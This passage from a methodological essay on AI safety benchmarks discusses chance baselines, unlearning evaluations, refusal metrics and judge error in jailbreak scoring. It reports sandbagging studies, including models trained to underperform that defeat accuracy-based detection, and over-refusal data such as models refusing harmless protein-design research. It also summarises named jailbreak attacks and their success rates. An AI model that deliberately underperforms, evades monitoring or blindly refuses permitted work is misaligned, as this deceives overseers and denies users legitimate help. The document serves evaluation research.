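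Their results can also be used to check the exam formula. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, its raw accuracy determines what it should score when it has to be right twice. Llama 3 70B Instruct had a raw accuracy of 80.3%, which predicts a score of 75.4%, and it scored 75.3%. Falcon 40B Instruct had a raw accuracy of 54.7%, which predicts 43.4%, and it scored 39.8%. The prediction is within four points for all ten models in the study, which are old models. It is usually a little high, probably because some answers that were neither known nor pure guesses changed with the order.

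Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, go further and ask each four-option question in 20 versions, made by reordering, removing or replacing the wrong options. A guesser would get all 20 right less than once in a billion questions, so the share of questions that a model gets right in every version removes guessing. But their final score is the raw accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap between the raw accuracy and that share. A guesser with a raw accuracy of 25% would still score about 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, so the final score doesn't remove guessing.

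### How lucky a guesser can get

Guessing averages 25% on four-option questions, but the score on any one test can be higher or lower. With n questions, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/n). For 100 questions that is 4.3 points, so 95% of guessers score within about 8.5 points of 25%, and a model could get 33 out of 100 by guessing alone.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the best-known test of hazardous knowledge, is much larger. Its four-option questions cover material related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The table uses the question count from *ICCU* (2026), which is about making models forget such material.

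| Test | Questions | Where 95% of guessers score |
|---|---|---|
| A small test | 100 | 16.5–33.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 20.8–29.2% |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 22.6–27.4% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 1,987 | 23.1–26.9% |

Dividing by 1 − 1/k widens these ranges by a third, so a guesser's normalised score on the 100-question test can easily fall anywhere between −0.11 and 0.11.

### Always answering C

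A test-taker who knows nothing can score above 1/k on k-option questions if the right answers are unevenly spread. If C is right on 35 of 100 questions, always answering C scores 35%, so 35% is the baseline to subtract. Goldwasser and Micali made the same adjustment for messages that are easy to predict.

Language models tend to favour certain answer letters. Fan and colleagues tested 28 models on questions with at least five options, and the models chose A 30.9% of the time, although it was right only 15.9% of the time. The options were in random order, so this bias didn't raise the models' scores. On a test whose author tended to put the right answer first, the same bias would have raised their scores and looked like knowledge.

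If "none of the above" is the right answer too often, a model can also beat random guessing by always choosing it. Raman and colleagues replace one option with "No other option is correct" and make it the right answer on exactly 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, so always choosing it does no better than guessing.

The most thorough remedy is to ask each question with its answer options in every possible order. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) does this with ten four-option questions, each in all 24 orders, so always choosing the same letter scores exactly 25%. The model answered 94.6% of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and 47.5% afterwards. Its raw accuracy fell by half, while its normalised score fell by two-thirds, from 0.93 to 0.30. These figures are imprecise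 because the test had only ten different questions.

### Answering without the question

Shuffling the options doesn't remove clues within them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. It also found that three large open models scored 55%, 51% and 50% when shown the options without the questions.

All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 32% of the test. If their successes had been independent, this would have happened on about 180 questions, so they were probably using many of the same clues. Some of this overlap may come from real knowledge of biology, which is sometimes enough to pick the true statement out of four without the question.

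O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and called the other 868 the robust subset. This subset still contains some clues. If we subtract 405 right answers from each model's total, the models score about 34%, 29% and 27% on the robust subset, again without seeing the questions.

These floors matter for the main experiment, which tested whether leaving hazardous biology out of the training data prevents a model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with documents about sensitive biology removed. The normalised scores below come from applying the formula to their results, with either 25% or the longest-option score as the baseline.

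| Training text | All questions | Normalised, baseline 25% | Normalised, baseline 46% | Robust questions | Normalised, baseline 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 0.37 | 0.13 | 43.2% | 0.24 |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 0.22 | −0.09 | 33.9% | 0.12 |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 0.20 | −0.11 | 34.7% | 0.13 |

On the full test, both filtered models do worse than a person who knows no biology and always picks the longest option. On the robust questions they score 34–35%, at least six standard errors above the 25% expected from random guessing. One of the options-only models reaches about 34% on the same questions, so the filtered models may know very little of the material, even though a margin that large would normally be clear evidence of leftover knowledge.

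O'Brien and colleagues also made a version that is closer to an open-ended test. The model gets the question without the options, and a program measures the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusting for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The rest make sense only with the options shown, for example because one option is "both A and C". Guessing still scores 25%, but the model can no longer compare the options. The filtered models scored at about chance level on this version, which supports the view that clues explain much of their success on the ordinary version.

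Low scores could also come from unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Each model's score on the robust questions rose by only about two points, so the filtered model's low score probably reflects a lack of knowledge.

Models used a different kind of shortcut in the economics test of Raman and colleagues. When asked for the investment that maximises profit, they tried each option in the formula and picked the best result instead of solving the problem. When GPT-4o, now an old model, had to finish its reasoning before it saw the options, its accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%. This drop of 6.1 percentage points cut its normalised score by about three-quarters, from 0.11 to 0.03. Without any options, none of the models tested exceeded 10% accuracy.

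### What a fall to 25% means

Unlearning researchers usually judge a method by how far it lowers a model's WMDP accuracy. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the usual standard for success, which is accuracy close to 25%. Other papers, such as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), set no lower limit and treat lower accuracy as stronger unlearning. However, a score far below 25% would suggest that the model still had the knowledge.

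Correcting for guessing makes successful unlearning look more complete. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU accuracy barely changed. This is a drop of less than 40% in the raw score, but the normalised score fell by 92%, from 0.24 to 0.02. The final accuracy is within the range expected from guessing.

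But 25% may be too low a target, because some WMDP questions are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions not to be dangerous, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions. The model under test started at 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the others, it would score

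(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

A method that pushes this model down to 25% has therefore probably removed harmless knowledge too.

The questions in WMDP also don't fully match the documents that come with it, which unlearning methods try to make the model forget. *SHRED* (2026) reports that keywords from the right answers appeared in those documents for only 46% of the cybersecurity questions, compared with 93% in biology. Many of these matches were coincidences. A model that forgot exactly what was in the documents could still answer many of the questions.

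A model without the relevant biology knowledge still scores above the 25% expected from random guessing, because the answer options contain clues. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text scored about 40% on the full test. A model that falls to 25% after unlearning has probably also lost its ability to use those clues, or has stopped trying to answer.

*Leak@k* (2025) provides some evidence that unlearning makes models avoid answering. In a test it describes, the biology questions had a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", which the original model chose 12.4% of the time. After unlearning with two common methods, the rate rose to 94.2% for negative preference optimisation (NPO) and 62.5% for representation misdirection (RMU). The NPO model also often wrote gibberish in response to open questions. If such a model has to choose one of the four real options,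 its answers may be close to random even if it retains the relevant knowledge.

### Knowledge behind a chance-level score

Researchers can test for hidden knowledge by giving the model a little more training and seeing whether its accuracy recovers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, discuss an earlier result in which unlearning with RMU cut a model's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Further training on five examples, none from the material to be forgotten, brought it back to 62.4%. On the normalised scale, these scores are 0.53, 0.07 and 0.50. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

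Recovery doesn't always mean that, however. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors and found that it got better at questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. It could only have picked up patterns in the questions. They also found that placing a particular string of characters before each of the biology questions raised another small model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This model hadn't gone through unlearning, so it had no suppressed knowledge to restore. A string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of the questions. The string might also have done something simpler, such as making the model favour longer options, which alone would score 46%.

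A good control is a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave further training on ordinary Wikipedia text to models whose original training data had been filtered to remove hazardous material, and to models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a model processes such material. The filtered models' scores stayed low, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia text clearly didn't supply the answers, so the circuit-breaking models must already have contained them.

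A model can also fail to recover because unlearning has ruined it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, then gave 11 of the resulting models the same modest retraining.

| Method | Fall in WMDP accuracy, relative to the original | Accuracy regained by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48% | 27 points |
| Adaptive RMU | 54% | 30 points |
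| Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA | 55–59% | at most 1.2 points |

Ataee and Triantafillou report that the three methods in the last row reduced WMDP accuracy to chance but also badly damaged the model's general abilities. All five methods look similarly successful when judged by WMDP accuracy alone, and the most destructive ones look best when judged by resistance to retraining. Only a test of general ability shows that the models produced by those destructive methods had collapsed.

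### Scores below chance

A model that scores 10% on 200 four-option questions is less likely to be guessing than one that scores 25%. Guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so 10% is about 4.9 standard errors below that average. The model's answers must therefore depend on something correlated with the correct ones.

This is also why cryptographers use an absolute value in |P − 1/2|. With four options, an attacker gains little from reversing wrong guesses. But a safety tester only wants to know whether the model has the knowledge, and a score far below chance is evidence that it does, however many options there are. Setting negative scores to zero would discard that evidence.

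The tester must first rule out more ordinary explanations for a score below chance. Refusals and badly formatted replies lower the score if they count as mistakes. Misleading clues, such as the length of an option, can also lower it. On a test where the longest option is right 46% of the time, a model that always picks the shortest would probably score below 25%, whether or not it knew any biology.

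Psychologists use below-chance scores to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of two-option questions right by guessing, so a much lower score suggests the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this on language models to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Three small models answered ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, with 500 questions per subject. Cacioli instructed them to underperform as if they were much weaker models.

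None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the chance level of 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. But when Cacioli told the models to pick the option they thought least likely to be correct, the same two scored below 10% in seven of their eight subject tests, with a low of 2.4%. They were therefore able to avoid right answers, but the instruction to underperform didn't make them do it. Each of the seven scores comes from only about 167 questions, so the highest, 8.4%, could easily be due to chance.

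The third model, Llama 3 8B, did underperform, but mainly by favouring certain letters. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options and found that the model still chose E about half the time. It answered 72.1% of questions correctly when the answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. In the original order, its overall accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, still more than twice the chance level. A test for below-chance scores would therefore have missed the underperformance, though a count of how often the model chose each letter would have revealed it.

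Cacioli warns that this sign comes from one small model given an explicit instruction, and that a more capable model might hide its knowledge without favouring any letter. Such a model would also have little reason to score below chance. In an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), which Cacioli cites, models trained to sandbag imitated the scores of weaker models well enough to defeat detection methods based on accuracy.

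## What a system that refuses blindly scores on refusal tests

On a four-option test with well-shuffled answers, every blind strategy averages about 25%. A refusal test made up only of harmful requests has no such fixed score for blind strategies. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. As Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". If every answer counts as a success for the attacker, a system that refuses at random with probability r has an ASR of 1 − r. A developer could therefore get any score by choosing r, even if the system could not recognise harm.

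Lee's definition of advantage doesn't help here. The system is now the player and has to tell whether each request is harmful, and the baseline is the best score any blind strategy can reach. Refusing everything gets a perfect score, so no system can beat the baseline, and the normalised formula divides by zero.

Repeated attempts expose random refusal but not blanket refusal. If a system refuses 95% of requests at random, an attacker with ten tries succeeds 40% of the time, while a system that refuses everything still has an attack success rate of zero.

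### Adding harmless requests

Testers can catch both policies by sending harmless requests too. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, and F the share of harmless ones. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is

J = H − F.

A blind policy refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate r, so its J is always r − r = 0. A perfect system has a J of 1. If a refusal counts as answering "harmful", then H is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate, so J is the same TPR − FPR that cryptographers use in the coin game. Here, a high value is good for the defender.

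Plain accuracy is a poor substitute because it depends on the mix of requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested ten open models on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. A system that refused all 850 would be 71% accurate. Averaging the share of harmful requests refused (H) with the share of harmless requests answered gives (1 + J)/2, which is 50% for every blind policy.

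### A cautious system and a discerning one

Suppose a developer has to choose between two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, H | 95% | 85% |
| Harmless requests refused, F | 40% | 3% |
| J | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Harmful requests answered | 5% | 15% |

B is much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, yet it answers three times as many harmful ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to discriminate from the willingness to refuse. It assumes that each request gives the system some impression of harmfulness, and that the system refuses when the impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions from harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

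d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.64. For the two systems,

A: d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.40) = 1.64 + 0.25 ≈ 1.90

B: d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.03) = 1.04 + 1.88 ≈ 2.92.

A blind policy has a d′ of zero. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], gives the position of the threshold, and a lower value means more refusals. It is −0.70 for A and 0.42 for B.

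If B's developer lowered its threshold until it refused 95% of harmful requests, the bell curves predict that it would refuse about 10% of harmless ones, a quarter of A's rate. A's lower ASR therefore seems to come from its readiness to refuse. This prediction is based on a single threshold, and only a test at other thresholds could confirm it. If B instead reached 95% by adding random refusals, it would have to refuse two-thirds of the requests it now answers, which would raise F to 68%.

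If neither threshold can change, the choice depends on costs. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful. Per request, A avoids 0.10π harmful answers that B would give, at the price of 0.37(1 − π) extra refusals of harmless requests. A is the better choice if one harmful answer is worse than

3.7 × (1 − π)/π

needless refusals. That is about 4 refusals if half of all requests are harmful, and about 3,700 if one in a thousand is. Few people would accept 3,700 needless refusals to prevent one insulting joke, but many would to prevent one working recipe for a pandemic virus. In the second case, the argument from absolute harm favours A despite its lower J. J itself gives the right ranking only when the two kinds of error cost the same in total, for example when they are equally bad and half the requests are harmful.

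In June 2026, Anthropic tuned Claude Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces tests of excessive refusal to XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A system that reacts to the word "kill", for example, might refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, it found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests.

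Current models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which screened models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found refusal rates of 0.4–2.8% on XSTest. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, the rates were 15.2–45.2%. A system's J can therefore fall by tens of points when the tester picks harder harmless requests.

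Ordinary questions are too easy a test of whether a system refuses harmless requests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences against jailbreaks refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions on average. On XSTest, their refusal rates were 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the undefended model's 12%.

A low refusal rate on harmless requests, like a high one on harmful requests, is not informative by itself, because a system that answers everything has an F of zero. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compared three filters on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. Llama Guard blocked 2.2% of them, and the other two each blocked at most 0.2%. *HE-Guardrail* attributes the lower rates to more permissive rules. Llama Guard also blocked more attacks than the other two.

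Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for both harmful and benign requests, for 16 policy areas in seven languages. The last three columns below show what the formulas give for those results.

| Model and setting | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% | 0.96 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
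| Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% | 0.98 | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| Sonnet 5, no system prompt | 96.67% | 0.59% | 0.96 | 4.4 | 0.34 |
| Sonnet 5, claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% | 0.98 | 4.6 | −0.12 |
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% | 0.95 | – | – |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% | 0.99 | 5.3 | 0.05 |

These values are approximate because Anthropic counts any response that doesn't facilitate the harm as harmless, even if it isn't a refusal. The first Fable 5.1 row has no d′ because z(0) is minus infinity. Log odds have the same problem when the baseline is zero.

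The system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, raised J for all three models. But for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, d′ barely changed while c fell by nearly half a unit. The prompt seems to have made these two models more likely to refuse without helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern in a controlled experiment with 72 system prompts and 13 models. Prompts that told the model to put refusal first gave an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that put answering first, and the difference went the same way in every model. More explicit instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The three commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their d′ values, such as 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, aren't comparable with those of the open models. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal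 Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses c and d′.

Anthropic ran the tests in the table without its production safeguards, so the near-zero refusal rates describe the models, not the deployed systems. The difference can be large. In the *Door-in-the-Face* screening, a classifier stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts before they reached Opus 5, and 517 of those 794 came from sets labelled harmless. Opus 5 itself wrote 790 refusals, so counting only those would have missed about half the total.

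Some of the figures developers publish cover only harmful requests. The higher refusal rate that OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra on cyber jailbreaks could in principle come from a greater readiness to refuse everything. But on a different set of challenging requests, OpenAI reports that Astra both handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. Changing the refusal threshold alone can't produce both improvements, so on that set Astra must have become better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

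Public rankings are also starting to use joint scoring. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that scores models on harmful and harmless requests together. Four of its five tests were already public, and the new fifth test checks whether models still refuse under common attacks.

### Which requests a system ought to refuse

Weidener and colleagues, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, scored 19 models on J directly. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks with the same framing but different targets. The harmless version involves a human protein, the "dual-use" version involves a toxin or a protein from a highly dangerous pathogen, and the third lies in between. A separate set of 15 prompts openly asks for help making something more harmful. The table gives J for each choice of harmful requests.

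| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | Openly harmful refused | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
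| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 10.7% | 0.06 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, and its refusals on these tasks were almost blind. Gemini scores nearly as badly on the dual-use requests but very well on the openly harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use comparison because they consider it harder and more relevant to biosecurity. But the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. One is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. Gemini's J of 0.13 may therefore reflect a policy of helping with such work rather than a failure to detect the toxin.

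GPT-5.4 Mini has the opposite pattern, but differences in scoring may explain part of it. A phrase-matching program scored the openly harmful set, while a panel of models scored the rest and counted deflections as refusals. Deflections made up about 15 of the 42 points on the dual-use prompts.

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, J fell by 65% because refusals of harmless requests more than doubled. Weidener and colleagues call this a loss of discrimination, but a lower threshold for refusing could also explain it on its own. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so H was already at its maximum and the data can't distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, researchers with harmless projects were refused more often, and the test shows no sign of extra protection.

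### Refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak

A system can be good at telling harmful plain requests from harmless ones and still refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. This is one possible reason for a negative Resilience Gap, and Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train their systems to refuse this way. A test with only harmful requests would make such a system look robust.

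*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a harm detector trained on plain requests flagged every harmful request in a jailbreak template, but also 78% of provocative yet harmless requests in the same template, so its J for requests in that form was only 0.22. Once the training data included harmless requests in jailbreak form, the false alarms fell to zero and J rose to 1. The attack success rate was the same for both detectors, so it could not have shown this improvement.

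The control is therefore to send harmless requests in the same jailbreak form as the harmful ones, alongside plain requests of both kinds. An invented system might give these results:

| Form of request | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 2% | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| In a jailbreak template | 96% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.9 |

On harmful requests alone, the jailbreak made this system look 6 percentage points safer. Its responses to harmless requests show that the system had mostly stopped distinguishing between harmful and harmless content and had begun refusing the jailbreak template itself.

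The harmless requests should closely match the harmful ones. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) puts both in the same position in the same role-play text, such as a military intelligence briefing. The harmless version keeps the topic and response format but removes the harmful aim. Such pairs are easy to get wrong, and one of the supposedly harmless requests turned out to be harmful. Testers can also use WildJailbreak, a public dataset with a section of harmless requests in jailbreak form. An eight-billion-parameter model in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) refused them 17.5% of the time.

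The tester also needs to record whether the system answered the harmless request properly, because a system can seem safe when it just didn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful. Genuine refusals made up 40% of these answers in Chinese and Hindi but only 17.9% in Igbo and Swahili, where 79.2% came from models that declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. A system that can't decode a Base64 request would also fail on the harmless version, even if it never refused.

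Refusing a message because of its form is sometimes reasonable. Honest users have little reason to tell a chatbot to ignore its rules, so a system that rejects every such message may inconvenience almost nobody. But people use role play, translation and structured data for ordinary work, so refusing those forms would inconvenience more of them. The harm from refusing a form depends on how often honest users write in it, which testers can estimate only from real traffic.

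## How judge errors set a floor for open-ended outputs

Blind guessing almost never succeeds on a free-text test, but a worthless attack can still score well above zero. If the judge mistakes 10% of failed responses for successes, its attack success rate (ASR) will be about 10%.

### From the true rate to the measured one

Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the success criterion. The judge labels a share TPR of these as successes, along with a share FPR of the failures, so the expected ASR is

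ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

A worthless attack has α = 0 and scores FPR. A perfect one has α = 1 and scores TPR. Solving for α gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply this correction to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

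If the judge never misses a success, TPR is 1 and the correction becomes (ASR − FPR)/(1 − FPR). This is the normalised advantage with the judge's false positive rate as the baseline G. If the judge misses some successes, the ceiling on ASR is TPR, which is below 1, so the normalised advantage understates α.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. With this judge, a true attack success rate of 5% would appear as 33%, and a true rate of 95% would appear as 87%. The raw rate is correct only when the true rate is 75%. Most attacks on well-defended systems succeed far less often than that, so this judge would overstate their success rates.

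Knowing a judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to correct its results. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that are equally unsafe, with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASR is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Only one pair of error rates fits each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
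| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Similarly, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones, which they rarely did with other models. Claude 2.1 is an old model with a distinctive way of responding safely. Chouldechova and colleagues also mention a judge that flagged responses containing only a special marker, such as the end-of-text marker.

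### How translation attacks went from first to last

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 harmful requests for each model, and compared three judges:

- Keyword matching counts a success if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, counts a success if its risk score exceeds 0.5.
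- Qwen3-30B follows the written instructions from StrongREJECT. It checks whether the response refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. A success needs a combined score above 0.5.

The table averages the results over the three models, so each figure covers 150 cases.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
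| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack puts the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the responses back into English. Of the eight attacks, it ranks first under keyword matching and the classifier but last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, the model restated the request. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 responses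 as successes, so it must have accepted at least 21 of the 31 translated requests.

Subtracting the unattacked baseline doesn't fix this. With keyword matching as the judge, the translation attack still scores 83.3 percentage points higher than the plain request, but with Qwen3-30B as the judge, it scores 5.3 points lower. Keyword matching rarely counts an ordinary refusal as a success, but it counts nearly any garbled translation as one, so the floor is much higher with the attack than without it.

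The strictest judge isn't necessarily right. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150. This gap may reflect different definitions of success as well as mistakes, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to separate the two. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts, which rank first when it is the judge.

### More tries give the judge more chances to be wrong

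When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests once, unaltered, no judge counted a success. When they sampled 100 responses to each request at a common temperature setting of 0.8, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier, 50% under Qwen3-30B and about 42% in an informal manual review. Repeated sampling therefore seems to have exposed real failures, but more than half of the keyword judge's successes were probably false. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

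If the judge mistakenly marks each failed response as a success with independent probability FPR, the floor after K tries is 1 − (1 − FPR)^K. An FPR of 1% gives a floor of 39.5% after 50 tries and 63% after 100. Keeping the floor below 5% with 100 tries would require an FPR of about 0.05%, or one error per 2,000 failed responses. The floor rises more slowly if the errors cluster on a few requests.

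Changing the number of tries also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as judge, rewriting initially beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five responses instead of one and cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. Some of DeepInception's gain may come from the judge having five chances to wrongly count a response as a success, but rewriting also had four fewer starting points.

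*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels on a larger scale, using responses from four open models to five attacks, counting direct requests as one. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper says that 22% were harmless, but its counts, and its remark that labels get rarer as severity rises, suggest that 22% were harmful.) The labellers counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a test of real usefulness would probably have confirmed fewer.

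That 22% is the judge's precision, which can be low even when the judge flags few harmless responses. Some attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request. If one response in 1,000 was harmful, a judge that caught every harmful response and flagged just 0.4% of the rest would have a precision of only 20%. In one comparison, the Best-of-N jailbreak had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision.

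The researchers also tested four other judges on an even mix of harmful and harmless responses from this set. Their average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. However, the title's comparison with a coin flip is too harsh for ordinary output, because one judge had already mislabeled every harmless response in the set as harmful.

### A correction that gives a negative rate

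MLCommons published its judge's error rates, so it should be possible to correct its results. On human-labelled responses, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones (FPR = 0.379) and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones (TPR = 0.836). If these rates held throughout the benchmark, every system's expected measured unsafe rate would lie between 37.9% and 83.6%, however safe or unsafe the system was.

The benchmark measured 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one. Applying the correction to the rate under attack gives

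α = (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ −0.42,

which is impossible. With thousands of responses, chance can't explain such a large discrepancy, so the published error rates can't hold across the benchmark. Provided the judge flags unsafe responses at least as often as safe ones, its FPR can't exceed the rate it reports. It must therefore have averaged at most about 19% under attack and 11% on plain requests. For plain requests about violent crime, where the measured rate was 1.56%, the limit is about 2%, give or take sampling error.

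The labelled set was quite different from the benchmark. It had 859 responses from 15 seeds, 10 attacks and 12 systems. Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are much harder to judge than responses to plain requests. An FPR is an average over many kinds of safe response, so it changes with the mix. Suppose a judge flags 1% of plain refusals and 40% of other safe responses. Its FPR would be about 38% on a labelled set where refusals make up 5% of the safe responses, but about 5% on a benchmark where they make up 90%.

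Lee and colleagues prove that the correction also works for a sample with a different true rate, as long as TPR and FPR stay the same. Their proof doesn't cover a sample whose safe responses are harder or easier to judge.

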